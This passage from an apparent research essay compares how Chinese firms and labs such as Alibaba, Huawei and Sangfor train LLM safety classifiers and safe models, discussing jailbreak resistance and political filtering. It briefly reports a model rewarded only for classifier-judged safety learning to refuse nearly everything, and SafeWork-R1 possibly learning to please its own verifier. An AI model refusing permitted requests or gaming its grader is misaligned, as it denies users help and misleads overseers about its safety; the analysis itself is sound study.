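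These figures can't show whether reviewers treat the two kinds equally, because the tally includes only defenses that became well known. If conferences rejected half of all trained defenses and a quarter of the training-free ones, and the rejected papers stayed obscure, the accepted papers would look much the same. ICLR publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview, including those of many rejected papers, so researchers could study the question directly. They would need to compare trained and training-free submissions of similar quality, and to separate complaints about training from complaints about weak tests.

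Until someone does this, it is unclear whether reviewers favor training-free defenses. Even if they do, the preference would explain a gap between universities and companies much better than one between China and the West. Academics usually need reviewers' approval to get credit for a defense, but a company can deploy one without it. OpenAI publishes its jailbreak results in system cards, which don't need a conference's acceptance. Anthropic submits some of its work to conferences, but it would have reason to train classifiers for Claude even if reviewers rejected every paper about them.

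## Trained safeguards from Chinese companies and well-resourced labs

Several Chinese companies and state laboratories have trained safeguards on a scale that few university groups could match, sometimes with university partners. If something about China itself led researchers to avoid training, these organizations should avoid it too. The best-documented of these safeguards is Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen language models.

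### How Alibaba built Qwen3Guard

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of safety classifiers with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each takes a user's request or a model's answer and returns a verdict and a category of harm. Anyone can download them. Qwen, the team that built them, says Alibaba Cloud also sells a guardrail service that runs on them.

The team fine-tuned ordinary Qwen3 models on 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. Language models wrote many of the requests, often in pairs with similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. The pairs keep a classifier from treating a harmless word like "make" as a warning sign. Safety-trained models rarely give harmful answers, so the team got harmful answers from models without safety training, as Anthropic did for its constitutional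 classifiers.

People labelled only a small part of the data. Several versions of Qwen voted on the rest, and on a sample that people had also labelled, the vote reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier that catches 90 of 100 harmful requests but also flags 30 harmless ones has a recall of 90%, a precision of 75% and an F1 of about 82%.

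Zhao and colleagues don't report their hardware. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them with the largest model would take about 51 hours on a single A100 by the earlier formula, or about three weeks at the speeds the Tsinghua group achieved. That would cost less than $1,000. Labeling the data with models of up to 235 billion parameters probably took far more computing power than the final training run.

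### A verdict with three levels

Qwen3Guard labels a text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The third label covers cases on which reasonable operators might disagree. To find these cases, the team split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, varying the proportion of safe examples to make one stricter than the other. Each pair then labeled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked a text as controversial when the two labels differed.

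An operator can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a test with a broad definition of harm, the largest model's F1 for requests is 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation test, the F1 is 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode.

The headline averages use whichever mode did better on each test, but an operator has to choose one mode before knowing what users will send. The table also gives averages for each mode on its own, calculated from the published scores of the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the earlier classifier with the best average on the same tests.

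| Texts judged | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better mode on each test | Best earlier classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English requests | 86.2% | 86.3% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| English answers | 83.6% | 82.4% | 83.9% | 79.9% |
| Chinese requests | 81.5% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 68.4% |
| Chinese requests, without the political test | 78.0% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 78.5% |
| Chinese answers | 85.9% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 63.0% |
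| Chinese answers, without the political test | 84.3% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 76.1% |

With its mode fixed, Qwen3Guard is slightly worse than the best earlier classifier on English requests and clearly better on answers. Much of its lead in Chinese comes from Alibaba's own test of politically sensitive topics, on which the earlier classifiers did very badly. Without that test, the lead on Chinese requests shrinks to about three points in loose mode and disappears in strict mode.

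All of these are fixed tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker may get past the classifier, and they report no testing comparable to Anthropic's, in which people were paid to attack the system over months.

### Checking an answer token by token

A second version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, judges an answer while the model is still writing it. To train it, the team needed to know where each harmful answer turned harmful, which a label for the whole answer doesn't show. They located the point automatically:

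1. They cut the answer after a given token and had several language models continue it from there.
2. The ordinary Qwen3Guard judged the completed answers. If it found at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the token went to a second check.
3. A larger Qwen model judged the text up to that token, without guessing what might follow.
4. The first token to fail both checks marked the start of the harmful part, and every later token received the same label.

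For example, 17 of 20 continuations would have to be harmful. The second check is needed because models sometimes continue an innocent opening in a harmful way.

Qwen3Guard-Stream has two small classifiers on top of its last layer, one for the request and one for the answer. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look harmful. Its F1 scores average about two points lower than those of the version that reads whole texts. In about 86% of 813 harmful answers, it flagged harm in the same sentence that human annotators had chosen. It did less well when the text included a model's long private reasoning, catching the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

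Alibaba used more than a million examples to train a classifier that works alongside any model. SafeProbing and TrajGuard do much the same job with far fewer examples.

Alibaba also used Qwen3Guard to train a model to answer safely. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for answers that the classifier considered safe, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. They then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. With the model's reasoning mode off, its share of safe answers on a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 86.5% according to one judge, and from 64.7% to 98.1% according to another. Refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. But with reasoning on, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

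### A second Alibaba classifier

In January 2026 another Alibaba team released a classifier trained on 2.8 million examples (*YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026). It outputs its verdict as the first token and can then generate an explanation. In the team's tests on jailbreak prompts, the larger version averaged an F1 of 97.6%, compared with 93.7% for Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

Some of XGuard's improvement may reflect the choice of tests, since several came from S-Eval, the collection around which the team built its categories and much of its training data. On ordinary answers, XGuard averaged 85.7% and Qwen3Guard 83.6% in strict mode. Without S-Eval, XGuard's average would be 84.9%, slightly below Qwen3Guard's 85.9% in loose mode.

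Operators can also give XGuard new rules in its prompt without retraining it. It scored an F1 of 0.91 on new rules for an online shop. A Qwen3 model of the same size without XGuard's training scored 0.49 when it answered immediately and 0.92 when it reasoned first. As at Anthropic, training mainly let the company get good results with less computation per request.

Chinese companies don't appear to train their safeguards on less data than Western ones. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists about 14,000 training examples for Meta's first Llama Guard and 515,000 for a recent Nvidia classifier, well below the figures for both Alibaba models. The comparison is rough because XGuard's total counts the same text several times with different instructions. *PGuard* (November 2026) still used Qwen3Guard as a baseline for testing a newer method.

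### Peking University's Safe RLHF and Aligner

Universities with enough equipment and labelled data have trained safeguards too. *Safe RLHF* (2023), from Peking University, starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The Peking researchers asked for separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, and trained one model to predict each. The language model then learns to maximize

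R − λ · C

where R is the predicted helpfulness of its answers and C their predicted harm. The weight λ rises while average harm is above a set limit and falls when it is below. If λ is 2, an answer with R = 5 and C = 3 scores −1, while a less helpful but harmless one with R = 3 and C = −1 scores 5.

The group applied this to Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a server with eight Nvidia A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers in the group's tests fell from about 53% to under 3%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. (The method, hardware and results are described from background knowledge of the paper.) A later version for images and text, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), reports improvements of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness.

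*Aligner* (2024), the separate model that corrects other models' answers, comes from the same university. In the Florida team's tests, it stopped most jailbreaks but slowed responses and refused more harmless questions. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time, so each correction can guide what the original model writes next.

Alibaba's XGuard team translated BeaverTails, the Peking group's collection of safety examples, into many languages and used the translations as training data.

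### SafeWork-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, did much more training for *SafeWork-R1* (2025). The lab started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles both images and text. It first fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning, then trained it in three stages of reinforcement learning, using trained verifiers to score its answers for safety, values and knowledge.

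Storing the values needed to train all the weights of such a model in the usual way would take about 15 A100s. The lab had many more chips than that, and tested its training system on 512 A800s using a 7-billion-parameter version of the model.

The average safety score on four benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 89.2%. When attackers spread a jailbreak over several messages, the share of harmless responses rose from 61% to 90%. But the lab's own safety verifier scored the jailbreak tests and had also guided the training, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that the verifier scores well. The researchers found some harmful answers that the verifier had not rated as very harmful.

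The effect on ability was mixed. The average score on five reasoning tests rose from 61.2% to 68.9%, helped by training that also targeted general skills, but the score on a test of following instructions exactly fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The lab says this drop is not significant, but a user who needs answers in a fixed format would probably notice it.

Zhejiang University worked with Huawei on DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model. According to Reuters reporter Baptista, Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend chips for the training, and DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, reported that the model blocked nearly 100% of 14 common kinds of harmful request but had a success rate of just over 40% against jailbreaks. If that is the share it blocked, more than half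 of the jailbreaks still worked. Huawei said the model lost less than 1% of its general ability (from background knowledge of its announcement).

Not every group needs a thousand chips to make a DeepSeek model safer. *RealSafe-R1* used 15,000 examples to train smaller models derived from R1.

| Project | Lead institution | What it trained | Known hardware | Company partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
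| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Separate classifiers, up to 8 billion parameters | Not reported | Alibaba itself |
| Safe RLHF | Peking University | A protected model with 7 billion parameters | Eight A800s | None known |
| SafeWork-R1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | A protected model with 72 billion parameters | 512 A800s in tests of the training system | None known |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Zhejiang University and Huawei | A version of DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 Ascend chips | Huawei |

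### What Chinese rules ask of providers

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is legally responsible for what the chatbot writes. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 9 gives providers the responsibilities of a producer of online content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report it, and correct the problem through measures such as training the model further. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

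A university that tests a defense on an open-weight model therefore has no such duty, while Alibaba does. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, adds numerical targets. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything. (This summary of the measures and the standard relies on background knowledge.)

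The rules don't oblige companies to train every safeguard. According to a report by Alibaba, described in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the company fine-tunes models on data adapted to Chinese regulations but also keeps a library of approved answers to common questions, which the system can use without any training. The system screens requests and answers only for questions that have no approved answer.

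### Political filtering and dangerous misuse

The Interim Measures give companies a reason to train safeguards, but much of the content they train against differs from what Anthropic's classifiers block. The Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state. They also cover terrorism, violence and discrimination, which many Western companies filter too.

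Qwen3Guard's categories reflect this mixture. One covers violence, including instructions for making weapons, while another covers "politically sensitive topics", defined as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. How much the political category covers depends on who decides what is false. High scores on Alibaba's political test therefore show that the classifier agrees with Alibaba's labels. They don't show whether it would stop someone seeking help with a biological weapon, and neither does the figure of nearly 100% that Huawei reported for political topics.

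Concordia AI concluded that Alibaba's practices mostly concerned compliance with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. Official attention to such risks has grown since. According to a later issue of AI Safety in China, a government-backed testing institute added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark in February 2026, though it was unclear when the institute would publish results for all of them. In April, China's main AI standards body listed safety guardrails among its priorities for the year. The director of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the body's new working group on AI safety.

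The method matters more than the target in explaining why groups train safeguards, because a company could use the same kind of classifier for either purpose by changing the training examples. But a Chinese company's large training effort isn't necessarily evidence of equally large protection against dangerous misuse.

### Training on customers' traffic

Companies also have the advantage of seeing what real users send. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail classifier that Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, uses to screen customers' AI traffic. Staff look for harmful requests that the classifier missed, helped by software that picks out clusters of unfamiliar messages.

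Once staff confirm a new problem, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples of it. The system keeps every example the current classifier misclassifies or labels with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones. It then trains a fresh classifier on these examples and all those kept from earlier rounds. The new version can replace the old one if its F1 reaches 95% on the new problem and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one.

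A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new problems. It failed on attacks in a language for which the models wrote poor examples. The problems that Ming and colleagues studied in detail included false claims about territorial sovereignty, on which F1 rose from 22% to 99%, and requests for help with gambling. This system too therefore mixes political control with other kinds of safety.

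The main training step took about six hours on eight H100s, or 48 chip-hours. The Tsinghua group's goal prioritization took 64 chip-hours on slower chips. Sangfor's advantage over a university therefore came more from having a stream of real failures, staff to check them and a product that needed regular updates than from the size of each training run.

The paper's first author was a student at the University of Science and Technology of China, which also helped produce Self-Reminder, and did the work during an internship at Sangfor. One case proves little, but it shows how a university researcher could work on repeatedly retraining a classifier once a company supplied the traffic and chips.

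### Institution or country

Alibaba, Huawei and Sangfor all train safeguards, as do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the earlier tally, Chinese and Western universities avoided training about equally often. Both comparisons suggest that whether a group trains its defenses depends more on the type of institution than on the country. Companies have a product to protect and enough requests to justify the cost of training.

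The evidence on companies is weaker than it looks, because these projects became known through their trained models. A company that relied on keyword lists and written instructions would have little reason to publish a paper about them. Chinese rules may also give companies more reason to train safeguards than Western rules do. If so, the country would matter too, but it would make trained safeguards more common, which is the opposite of what the original claim suggests.

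Some well-equipped university groups still avoid training, which counts against an explanation based on resources. Peking University produced Safe RLHF and Aligner, but also ICD, RAIN and PAT, three of the training-free defenses in the tally (again judging from background knowledge of the papers). Different groups there may have had very different equipment, but access to a rich university's resources evidently doesn't determine whether a group chooses training. TrajGuard's developers, at a national research center, also chose a method that doesn't change the model's weights.

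A better test would follow the same researchers as their circumstances change. If groups that gain a company partner, more chips or access to user traffic start training safeguards more often, institutional resources are probably a cause. If they keep writing prompts and steering hidden states, habit, scientific interest or the wish for a method that others can easily use would better explain their choice.
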